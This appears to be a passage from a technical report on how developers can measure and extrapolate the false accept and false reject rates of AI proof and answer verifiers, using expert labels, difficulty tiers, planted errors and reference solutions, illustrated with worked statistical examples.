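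A developer can search for missing criteria before training. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has one model write an answer intended to satisfy every criterion, then gives another model only the task and that answer and asks what is missing. It also generates deliberately poor answers whose flaws the rubric might miss. Replacing the reviewing model with an expert would anchor this search better. Criteria written by experts also benefit from review. In *ProfBench*, reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage.

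### Step-by-step checking compared with whole-proof checking

A developer can expose some faults between steps by reorganising the proof before checking it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. For each module, a verifier receives the full argument, along with the premises and conclusions of any other modules that the argument uses. The verifier assumes those other modules are correct and checks whether the module's conclusion follows.

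One olympiad solution proved that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma wrongly used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The verifier caught the mistake because the module placed the earlier result next to the argument that misused it.

After the module checks, another model call selects the objections serious enough to count. The developer can repeat the process several times and reject a proof if any run finds an error. Repetition catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

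Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model to check the original proof in one pass. They measured recall (the share of known errors found) and precision (the share of reported errors that matched a known one).

On the *Hard2Verify* solutions, both methods found about 90% of the flawed steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. When judging whole proofs, the modular method found many more of the flawed ones, but its precision was not consistently better.

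Another test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. The modular method found more of these errors than the other method and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors. The authors may not have found or disclosed every error, so some of the unmatched objections may have been correct, and the measured precision is a lower bound.

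The third test used AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed for First Proof. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modular method found 66% of the errors and the whole-proof method found 54%, with almost the same precision (0.77 and 0.76). The set contained only 24 errors, so the difference is about three errors. The researchers kept 16 of 39 proofs, leaving out proofs the referees disagreed on and all those from one error-prone system, so the result doesn't cover the proofs that were hardest for experts to label.

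For this test, they also added a separate check that the proof addressed the assigned problem. The rewriting step needs checking too, because a model may silently repair an error or introduce a new one. On *Hard2Verify*, the method performed worse without a comparison between the original and rewritten proofs, and also when the verifier checked the rewritten proof in one pass instead of module by module. Both reduced versions still beat checking the original proof, so some of the benefit comes from rewriting the proof, not only from checking its modules separately.

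In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tried a stricter method on 21 First Proof solutions, 11 valid and 10 invalid. An agent expands each step into a more detailed argument and records which statements come from the proof, which come from outside sources and which are basic background. It accepts a proof only if it can verify every step. It rechecks any flaw it finds before rejecting the proof, and it also rejects proofs on which it stops making progress.

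| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4 | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| One sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-by-step agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Rejecting an invalid proof counted as correct only if the method also found a real flaw in it. Both step-by-step methods beat whole-proof checking, but the strict agent did no better overall than checking one sentence at a time, because it caught one more invalid proof but also rejected one more valid one.

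The three valid proofs that the agent rejected relied on unstated conventions. One assumed that a mathematical group was linear, which specialists in that area take for granted but the general definition doesn't guarantee. Experts who label isolated steps could reject valid ones for the same reason, so the developer should give them the field's conventions along with the premises.

The sample is too small to show that the agent is safe. It accepted none of the 10 invalid proofs, but its false accept rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. Sun selected the proofs for their clear verdicts. The three runs gave identical verdicts, so repetition doesn't enlarge the sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly with a single prompt asking it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had learned from public First Proof material,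 but the result still makes it hard to conclude that strict step-by-step checking is necessary.

The benefit may also depend on the model. Pandit and colleagues tested 23 models with two methods. In one, they asked the model directly for the first flawed step. In the other, they asked it to judge every step and took the first one it rejected. They scored the results from 0 to 100 on a measure that is high only if the model does well on both sound and flawed solutions. Judging every step raised the score for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52 to 63, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45 to 34. A developer should therefore compare the two methods on the verifier they plan to use.

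### Testing the decomposition on whole outputs

Expert labels on individual checks show whether the verifier answers those checks correctly, but not whether the developer split the judgement into the right checks. To test the split, the developer needs some outputs that experts can judge as a whole. One group of experts judges these outputs without seeing the list of checks. A second group labels every check on the same outputs without seeing the first group's verdicts. The developer then compares the check labels with the verdicts. Because experts label the checks, the verifier's mistakes don't affect this comparison.

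Suppose the physicists can fully judge some shorter derivations, and the second group labels every step as sound in 60 of them. If 6 of those 60 are wrong overall, the checks miss a fault in 10% of the derivations that pass every check, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. Even if all 60 were right, the true rate could still be almost 5%. Experts should recheck the 6 failures, because each may come from a mislabelled step rather than a missing case or a false link.

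The developer should also sample outputs that failed a check. A derivation may contain a false remark that its conclusion doesn't use, and a rubric may require one method when another works equally well. Splitting would then reject good outputs even if the experts and the verifier answered every check correctly.

The developer can use the measured miss rate to correct an estimate for harder outputs. If experts label every step in a random sample of the 4,000 hard derivations and find that a third contain only sound steps, a 10% miss rate implies that about 30% of the derivations are right. If the miss rate is anywhere in its interval of 4% to 21%, the estimate would be between 26% and 32%, before counting the uncertainty in the one-third figure.

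This estimate assumes that the miss rate is the same for longer derivations as for shorter ones. The rate probably rises with length, because a 10-step derivation has 45 pairs of steps that could be falsely linked, while a 40-step one has 780. The developer can check for a rise by measuring the rate separately for short and medium-length derivations, but the rate for the longest ones will remain unknown until somebody can establish whether some of them are correct as a whole.

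## Extrapolating a verifier's accuracy from easier tasks to harder ones

A developer who has measured an error rate on short and medium-length derivations may hope to extend the trend to the longest ones, which nobody can label. The same can be done with the verifier's own error rates. The developer measures how they change with difficulty on outputs that experts can label, then extends that trend to harder outputs that they cannot.

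Easy-to-hard generalisation means that training on easy tasks makes a model better at hard ones. A verifier can generalise in this sense and be useful on hard tasks even if its developer doesn't know how often it is wrong on them. To anchor the verifier, the developer also has to be able to predict its error rates on hard tasks from labels on easy tasks, which needs separate evidence.

Suppose a verifier gives each physics solution a score between 0 and 1 and accepts anything above 0.5. On easy problems, right solutions score about 0.9 and wrong ones about 0.2. On hard problems, right solutions still score about 0.9, but wrong ones score about 0.7. A developer who samples several solutions to a hard problem and keeps the highest-scoring one will still usually get a right solution. But the verifier now accepts almost every wrong solution, which the developer could not have predicted from the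 scores on easy problems.

### Verifiers trained on easy labels

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the first claim. It used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The team trained evaluators on labelled solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 and used them on all five levels. Some evaluators scored each step of a solution, some scored the final answer, and some did both. For each test problem, another model wrote many solutions, and the team either picked the one with the highest score or took a vote weighted by score.

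This approach solved 52.5% of 500 test problems with a 34-billion-parameter model and 1,024 solutions per problem. Models trained on the same easy levels reached at most 46.0% with a plain majority vote over 256 solutions. The larger number of solutions may explain some of that gap, but the evaluators also improved results on levels 4 and 5 with equal numbers of solutions.

Sun and colleagues measured the gain from re-ranking, not how often the evaluators judged solutions correctly. Re-ranking works as long as right solutions tend to score higher than wrong ones on the same problem, as in the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labels on easy problems can produce a useful verifier, but almost no evidence that they can predict its false accept rate.

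Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied models that answer questions, not verifiers. They compared accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or on none:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

On four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college level, training a model on easy questions usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard ones did. For example, if a model's accuracy on hard questions rose from 50% to 60% after training on hard questions and to 58% after training on easy ones, the figure would be 80%. Easy training data sometimes did better than hard data, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contained more mistakes.

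A model can recover the whole gap and still get most hard questions wrong, so the measure does not indicate how accurate the model will be. Calculating it also requires labels on the hard questions. Hase and colleagues also found that their seven measures of hardness, which included grade level, expert ratings and question length, could differ considerably on which questions were hard. Performance seemed to decline when the training questions were much easier than the test questions.

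*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) showed that decline more clearly by dividing difficulty into finer levels. The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models and divided each benchmark into ten equal bins. They then trained models on one bin and tested them on the other nine. The benefit was greatest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, until some models did worse than they had before training.

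Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated generalisation. Many questions that are hard for people are easy for models, and with only two or three levels of difficulty, the training questions were never much easier or harder than the test questions. But like the earlier studies, theirs trained models to answer questions rather than to check answers. Sun and colleagues found that evaluators generalised better than the models that wrote the solutions, so a verifier may lose less accuracy than these results suggest.

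Newer work suggests that verifiers generalise partially. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) applied a reward model (a model trained to score answers) built for mathematics to answers that are hard to check. It reports that such models can generalise to these answers, even though developers train them mostly on answers a program can check. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) is less encouraging, because every judge it tested did somewhat worse on questions outside its training data, and most had trouble with answers from newer models. Given these results, a developer could reasonably train a verifier on easy labels, but would still have to measure how much accuracy it loses on harder tasks.

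### How error rates change with difficulty

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. Fifteen language models each made 64 attempts at every one of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The paper defined a problem's difficulty as its average failure rate across all the models. The same models then acted as verifiers and judged a sample of the solutions without seeing the correct answers.

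As problems got harder, the verifiers' false reject rate rose, while their false accept rate showed no clear trend.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation for the first result is that these verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, two people each have a bag of five differently coloured balls, and each in turn moves a random ball into the other's bag. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5, so it rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejects contained a mistake of this kind, according to another model that read its explanations.

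The same mechanism may explain why false accepts did not rise. If a verifier only solved the problem and compared answers, its error rates would follow from two numbers:

sensitivity = v

false accept rate = (1 − v) × m

Here v is the chance that the verifier solves the problem, and m is the chance that a wrong solution gives the same answer as the verifier when the verifier is also wrong. If v falls from 90% on easy problems to 40% on hard ones, sensitivity falls by 50 points. The false accept rate rises only from 1% to 6% if m is 10%, but from 5% to 30% if m is 50%.

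m is higher for multiple-choice questions because there are few wrong answers to choose from. Suppose a question has three options, solvers' errors are evenly split between the two wrong options, and the verifier never finds the right one. Its sensitivity is then zero, and it accepts half of the wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why verifiers did worse than guessing on the hardest verbal reasoning questions. m would be higher still, even for open questions, if models tend to give the same wrong answers.

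Two of their other results make it risky to assume that the false accept rate stays flat as problems get harder. It rose for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where they reason at length before giving a verdict, as many verifiers now do.

The verifier's accuracy also depended heavily on which system produced the solutions. On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models made fewer arithmetic slips and contradicted themselves less often, so their remaining errors were harder to detect. A developer who measures easy tiers on last year's system and hard tiers on this year's would be unable to separate the effect of the system from the effect of difficulty.

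On medium problems, verifiers that were better solvers were steadily better judges. On harder mathematics problems, which 10% to 30% of attempts solved, the average of sensitivity and specificity levelled off at around 0.65 (a Youden's J of about 0.3) even as verifiers became better solvers. A trend that holds on medium problems may therefore flatten out or break on hard ones.

Proofs have no final answer to compare, so they are a useful second case. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, then tested 11 verifiers on them. They reported separate results for 91 proofs that answered doctoral qualifying-exam problems. The figures below count a verdict as correct only if the verifier's explanation also agreed well enough with the experts' analysis.

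| Verifier | Valid proofs, all | Valid proofs, doctoral | Invalid proofs, all | Invalid proofs, doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 79% | 53% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 68% | 56% | 63% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 96% | 35% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 99% | 39% | 41% |

On valid proofs, six of the 11 verifiers did worse at doctoral level and five did better. On invalid proofs, ten did at least slightly better. These results don't suggest that false accepts rise with difficulty, but the comparison is weak. If the 91 proofs were evenly split between valid and invalid, the standard error of each doctoral figure could be about 7 points. The verifiers' results also aren't independent, because they all judged the same 91 proofs. The selection of proofs may also hide a trend. Kong and colleagues ran a verifier several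 times on each proof and dropped the ones that were trivial to judge, so the remaining undergraduate proofs are unusually hard to verify for their level.

GPT-5.5's drop of 26 points on valid proofs is too large to be chance. Across the whole benchmark it rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. Zhou and colleagues describe a different cause, failed solutions, which also raises the false reject rate. Kimi-K2.6 barely changed on the same proofs. A developer therefore has to measure the trend on the verifier in question instead of taking it from a published study of other verifiers.

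### Sorting outputs without knowing the answers

To measure how the verifier's accuracy changes with difficulty, the developer divides the outputs into tiers of increasing difficulty. Measuring difficulty must not require knowing the correct verdict, because the developer has to place the unlabelled outputs on the same scale.

One option is to have a model attempt each problem several times and see how much its answers vary. Zhou and colleagues used the entropy of the answers, divided by its largest possible value:

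difficulty = −Σ p log p / log K

K is the number of attempts, and p is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. With eight attempts, the difficulty is 0 if all the answers agree, 1 if all differ, and 0.58 if one answer appears four times, another twice and two others once each. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, made the eight attempts, tiers based on this measure showed the same trends as tiers based on the true failure rates.

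Bao, Cui and colleagues (*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, 2026) compared several measures of this kind with the share of other models that got each problem wrong. They also reworded each problem in seven ways and counted how often the answers disagreed. The table gives the average rank correlations on two sets of competition mathematics problems, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | E2H-AMC | HARP |
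|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between rewordings | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The first three also distinguished harder problems from easier ones among those the model had answered correctly, so they capture more than the model's own failures. Still, a correlation of 0.5 leaves many problems in the wrong tier. The ranking also depends on which models' failures define difficulty. When Bao and colleagues split their eight reference models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP.

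Measures based on disagreement can rate a hard problem as easy. If every attempt at a problem reaches the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero and the problem is placed in the easiest tier. A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers is most likely to accept a wrong solution on these problems. The developer can reduce this risk by combining disagreement with a feature such as length, or by using several unrelated models for the attempts.

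Asking a model how hard a problem is works poorly. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often rated hard programming problems as easy, and rated nearly all the hard problems it had written itself as medium. Comparisons may be easier for a model than ratings. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) mentions work that asks a model which of two problems is harder and turns many such judgements into a score for each problem. It also mentions estimating difficulty from a model's internal representations. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that these representations track human difficulty ratings more closely than they track model-derived ratings, and that the match with model-derived ratings got worse during reinforcement learning.

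How hard a problem is for people is often barely related to how hard it is for models. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps in a problem correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. Expert labels run out where problems are hard for people, but a measure based on models may place many of those outputs in the middle tiers, next to outputs that experts labelled easily. The developer would then appear to have labels at every level of difficulty, though the labels within a tier may cover only the arguments that were easiest for people to follow.

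### Fitting a trend and hiding a tier

Once the tiers are fixed, the developer measures the false accept rate and the false reject rate in each labelled tier and fits a separate curve to each rate, since the two can change differently across tiers. All the outputs should come from the same version of the system, and the verifier should run the same way throughout.

Suppose a developer has three tiers of physics solutions, and experts have found 300 wrong solutions in each. The verifier accepts 15 of these wrong solutions in the first tier, 24 in the second and 39 in the third, so its false accept rates are 5%, 8% and 13%. The developer wants to know the rate in tier 5, where nobody can label the solutions.

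The simplest choice is a straight line. Fitted by least squares, which minimises the squared distances from the observed rates, it is:

false accept rate = 0.67% + 4% × tier

Another common choice is a straight line in the log-odds. If f is the false accept rate, the odds are f / (1 − f), and the fit is:

log(f / (1 − f)) = −3.473 + 0.522 × tier

This multiplies the odds of a false accept by about 1.7 from each tier to the next. It also keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%, which a straight line doesn't.

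| Tier | Observed | Straight line | Line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 13% | 12.7% | 12.9% |
| 4 | no labels | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| 5 | no labels | 20.7% | 29.6% |
| 6 | no labels | 24.7% | 41.5% |

In the labelled tiers, the two curves differ by at most 0.6 points, while the observed rates have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.9 points. The log-odds curve fits a little better, but that could easily be chance. The developer would need about 12,000 wrong solutions in each tier, instead of 300, to tell the curves apart four times out of five.

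In tier 5, the curves differ by 9 points. If the verifier accepts 57% of the solutions there and its sensitivity is 90%, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate of 52% correct using the straight line and 45% using the log-odds line. A claim that most of the solutions are correct would therefore depend on the developer's choice of curve.

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. The 95% interval for tier 5 runs from 13% to 28% with the straight line and from 15% to 50% with the log-odds line. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were the true one, so neither includes the risk of having picked the wrong curve. Sensitivity needs a separate projection, which has its own uncertainty.

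The developer can test the method by hiding the hardest labelled tier, predicting its error rates from the easier tiers, and comparing the predictions with the rates observed from the labels. With tier 3 hidden, the straight line predicts a false accept rate of 11% and the log-odds line predicts 12.6%. The observed rate is 13%, so both pass the test.

Assuming that the rate stays at tier 2's 8% gives a forecast that misses by 5 points, or about two standard errors, so the labels give some reason to think that the rate rises. With 300 wrong solutions per tier, the test would detect an error in the straight line's prediction four times out of five only if the hidden rate were at least about 23%, roughly twice the prediction. Passing the test therefore rules out a sharp break between tiers 2 and 3, but not much else.

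The test also extrapolates by only one tier. The developer predicted tier 3 from tier 2 and below, but wants to make a claim about tier 5, which is two tiers beyond the last labels. With five labelled tiers, the developer could test a two-tier extrapolation by fitting the first three and predicting the fifth. With only three, the developer can report 17% to 20% for tier 4, before sampling error, as a one-tier projection like the one tested. Any figure for tier 5 should carry a warning that it extrapolates further than the test did.

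The developer has to choose the difficulty measure, the tier boundaries and the curves before looking at the hidden labels. Otherwise the test has the same flaw as measuring a verifier's error on labels that helped to build it. A new sample of labels from the hidden tier would partly fix this, though the difficulty measure would still be one chosen to suit that tier.

### Hard tasks with labels and hard tasks without

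Every study described here measured success on hard tasks with known answers. MATH has an answer key for levels 4 and 5. Zhou and colleagues chose problems with objective answers, and they expect their findings to extend to any field where people can reliably define and check correctness. Kong and colleagues discarded proofs that could not be labeled reliably. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not carry over to fields where reliable labels are hard to get, which are the fields where a developer would want to extrapolate beyond the available labels.

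The objection is serious because outputs that nobody can label may differ from the labelled ones in more than difficulty. In the earlier physics example, the verifier's false accept rate was 32% on the solutions the two physicists could label and 57% on the 4,000 long derivations from a subfield they didn't know. Suppose the developer sorts the labelled solutions into three tiers by length and finds rates of 27%, 32% and 37%, and that the unlabelled derivations are two tiers beyond the longest of these. Extrapolating with a straight line gives 47% for the derivations, and extrapolating in log-odds gives 48%, both well below the actual 57%.

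Both predictions are about 10 points too low, because the unlabelled derivations are not only longer but also from a different subfield, and the labelled tiers contain no information about that subfield. The close agreement between the curves shows only that the choice of curve makes little difference here, though the developer would probably find it reassuring. Using these rates, the developer would estimate that about 44% of the hard derivations are right. This is better than the 58% estimated by borrowing the error rates unchanged, but still about 14 points above the true 30%.

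The best reply is to choose which labels to hide according to who could provide them. Suppose the developer hires a specialist who can label a random 200 of the 4,000 derivations. The developer hides those labels, predicts the verifier's error rates on these derivations from the two physicists' labels alone, and then compares the predictions with the error rates calculated from the specialist's labels. This tests whether the trend holds for derivations the generalists can't label. In the example, the prediction would probably fail, since the verifier would accept about 80 of the roughly 140 wrong derivations, not the predicted 66 or 67. The developer would then know not to trust length as the only measure of difficulty.

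The same design works when outputs differ in how long they take to check. Experts label some outputs within an hour and spend a full day on others that they could not settle in an hour. The developer uses the verifier's errors on the first group to predict its errors on the second. If such predictions hold across several boundaries between easier and harder tasks, in several subfields, that is inductive evidence that they will hold across the next one. The evidence is strongest when the next boundary is of a kind the developer has already tested. Success in predicting errors on outputs that took a day to check is better evidence about outputs that would take a week than about a proposed reaction mechanism that no laboratory has studied.

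Some results are too new for anyone to judge, so a better expert or more time cannot produce labels for them. The developer can still record a prediction of the verifier's error rate on these results now, along with the measure and curve behind it, and score the prediction if experiments later settle enough of the results. Until then, the projection assumes that the trend continues, and anyone who uses it should say so.

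## Testing a verifier on hard items whose answer is already known

A developer can measure a verifier's error rates directly, rather than project them, by testing it on hard items with known answers, like the ones used to test the experts. No one has to judge these items again. The developer can plant errors in sound work, use reference solutions that the judged system never sees, rely on machine-checked results, or wait for an experiment or a retraction. These verdicts can be more reliable than an expert's, but the items may differ from the system's real failures, so the measured error rates may still not transfer.

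### Planting errors in sound work

Planting an error means taking an output known to be right and making it wrong. For example, someone could flip a sign in step 17 of a 40-step physics derivation and carry the consequences through to the end. That person has to understand the altered steps but doesn't have to search the whole derivation for unknown flaws. The verifier's false accept rate is the share of altered outputs it accepts, and its false reject rate is the share of untouched originals it rejects. The main difficulty is finding hard work that is known to be sound, such as textbook derivations or published results that other people have relied on.

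Suppose the verifier catches all of 60 planted errors. The highest miss rate compatible with this at 95% confidence solves:

(1 − miss rate)⁶⁰ = 0.05

With no misses on 60 independent errors, the upper limit on the miss rate is 4.9%, and a single miss would raise it to 7.7%. If the developer planted ten errors in each of six derivations, and misses within a derivation had a correlation of 0.1, the 60 errors would carry as much information as about 32 independent ones. The limit with no misses would then be about 9%.

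The limit also applies only to errors of the planted kind. If those represent a share w of the system's real errors, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, then:

false accept rate ≤ (w × 4.9%) + (1 − w)

With w at 70%, the false accept rate could be as high as 33%.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found that a confidence score caught planted errors more often than errors the model made itself. The score is used to decide whether to pass or withhold a language model's answer to a question about a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Fixed rules covered four of the kinds and caught every error. For the kinds that depended on a language-model judge, the score withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself.

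The score also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered right answers. If those answers were typical of the model's right answers, Youden's J on real errors was about 0.1 at best. Testing on planted errors alone would have made the verifier look far better.

### Checking that the planted labels are right

A planted label is wrong if the original was already flawed or if the change did no harm. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors and counted any objection that matched none of them as a false alarm, even if it correctly identified a flaw in the original. A developer can avoid this by asking an expert to check each objection to an unaltered output. This is much easier than checking the whole output, because the expert knows where to look.

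*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested judges without human checks. A program degraded reference answers by cutting or shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names or adding repetition. A judge then had to choose the better of the original and the degraded version. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose the original 84% of the time in Hindi, 82% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili.

The method costs almost nothing, but some of its labels may be wrong because shortening a rambling answer can improve it, and changing numbers has no effect on a text that contains none. The program finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. Each language also had only ten reference answers, reused in 200 judgements. Even with perfect labels, the test would show how often the judge prefers the better of two answers, not how often it would accept a bad answer shown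 alone.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked their labels in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. In their tasks, an AI agent sees examples of what a scientific program does and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The verifier compares the two programs' outputs on hidden inputs. The team first tested the verifier by making conspicuous changes to correct outputs, then switched to subtler ones because conspicuous changes can make a verifier look more reliable than it is. One of the subtler changes produced the output a program would give if it ignored one of its inputs.

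The verifier rejected all 28,808 wrong outputs in this harder test, but the team had also used the test to adjust it. They then froze the verifier and made 1,200 new outputs:

| Type of output | Meant to be right | Wrongly rejected | Meant to be wrong | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 376 | 0 | 752 | 2 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 24 | 6 | 48 | 1 |

The false reject rate was 1.5% overall but 25% for shapes. All six false rejects were shapes that the program had divided into surface pieces in a different but equally valid way.

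Two annotators then reviewed 200 of the outputs without knowing which were meant to be wrong. After resolving their disagreements, they agreed with 98% of the planted labels, but with only 14 of 16 in eight tasks that the team had marked as risky beforehand. The verifier accepted 2 of the 100 outputs the annotators judged wrong and rejected 2 of the 100 they judged right. The 95% interval for each error rate is about 0.2% to 7%.

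The planted labels were therefore wrong about as often as the verifier. A developer who wants to measure error rates of a few per cent has to check a sample of the labels, because label errors alone could produce a rate that high. Here the check was fairly easy, since the original program gave a correct output to compare against.

### Whether the verifier found the planted error

A verifier can reject a planted item for the wrong reason, as GPT-5 did with some of the *Hard2Verify* solutions. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested for this with flawed solutions in which experts had described or located the errors. Models had made some of these errors by mistake, and experts or models had inserted the others on purpose. The table shows how often the best of eight models identified the right flaw. A language model judged this by comparing each explanation with the experts'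 account.

| Material | Origin of the flaws | Best model | Baseline | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Models' own mistakes | 80% | 34% | One clinician |
| Surgery, by sentence | Models' own mistakes | 82% | 85% | Majority of three clinicians |
| Lojban (a constructed language), by sentence | Models' own mistakes | 87% | 87% | One expert |
| Graduate-level science | Written by experts | 69% | 79% | o3, given the correct solution |
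| University-level theorems | Written by models | 87% | 91% | o3, given the correct solution |

The single clinician's low score suggests that a new label from a single expert would have been a poor anchor for these medical answers. The dataset's labels came from several clinicians, so they did not depend on one person's judgement. The last two baselines come from OpenAI's o3 model with extra information, so they do not measure human performance.

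On the science questions, the best F1 score for telling right solutions from flawed ones was 0.80, only 0.13 above what accepting every solution would have scored. A developer should therefore count a planted error as caught only if the verifier identifies it, and separately report rejections that don't identify the error.

Flaws were also harder to find when the conclusion was right. In one test, the models had to find mistakes in arguments about whether a program worked. When the test included only flawed arguments with the correct conclusion, the best model's success rate fell from 77% to 40%, and the experts' from 60% to 26%. If the verifier's job is to judge arguments as well as answers, some planted errors should leave the final answer unchanged.

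### Comparing planted and natural errors

Planted errors can leave clues that natural ones don't. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives an example in which an altered abstract claims a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results section still reports 2.25. A verifier can catch this by comparing the two passages, but the comparison would miss a faulty measurement, which would produce the same wrong number in both. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* avoids such contradictions by running each altered query and having the model rewrite its answer from the new results.

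Formatting can also reveal a planted error. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking financial statements, includes a version with rounded figures because the decimal places in unrounded figures could show which numbers were altered.

The mix of errors in the test also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models found omissions the hardest type of error to detect, so a test with few omissions would make a verifier look better. A set of convincing errors can still have the wrong mix. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators mistook 84% of model-written submissions for students' work, yet most of the bugs in them were clean mistakes in conditions or boundaries, while students' errors were more varied.

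Planted errors can also be harder than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and asked them to confirm that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to catch than natural ones. However, a reviewer had already noticed each of the natural bugs, so the comparison left out the hardest natural bugs. In Li and colleagues' tasks, more than half of the agents' executable programs gave the same output for different hidden inputs, which is a much cruder failure than most of the planted errors.

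A developer can test whether planted and natural errors are equally hard to find by using outputs that experts can label. Experts fully check a random sample, so the natural errors they find were not selected for being easy to notice. The developer then plants errors in the sound outputs from that sample, matching the natural ones by type, length and subfield, and compares the verifier's miss rates on the two kinds. The developer can also train a separate model to tell altered outputs from natural ones. If that model succeeds, the alterations leave traces that the verifier could also use. McAleese and colleagues ran this second check and found that small models did poorly at telling the outputs apart, although larger ones did better.

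Finding no significant difference between planted and natural errors does not show that they are alike. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of fabricated citations, compared synthetic and real examples on title length, number of authors and year. It found no significant difference for six of nine types, but with only about 5 to 20 real examples per type, the tests could easily have missed one. Suppose a verifier's true miss rate is 20% for both planted and natural errors. With 60 planted and 20 natural errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates would extend about 20 points either way. The developer would need about 275 errors of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 10 points of each other.

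If the rates differ, correcting for the difference on harder outputs requires another assumption. Suppose the verifier misses 10% of planted errors and 30% of natural ones on outputs that experts can label, and 20% of planted errors on the hard derivations. It would miss 60% of natural errors on the hard derivations if the ratio between the miss rates stays the same, or 49% if the ratio between the odds of a miss stays the same. The developer should report both figures.

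### Reference solutions that only the verifier sees

A reference solution lets the developer label the system's own outputs, so the verifier is tested on errors the system actually makes. The system attempts a hard problem without the solution, and a grader who has the solution judges the attempt. The developer then compares the grader's verdicts with those of the ordinary verifier, which works without the solution, to measure how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

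In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) studied how much privileged information, such as a reference solution, helps a language model to grade. They used olympiad-level mathematics problems and had experts compare 136 pairs of solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts correlated with the experts' judgements at about 0.34 without the reference solution and 0.71 with it. A program that only compared final answers reached 0.60, so much of the benefit may have come from knowing the final answer.

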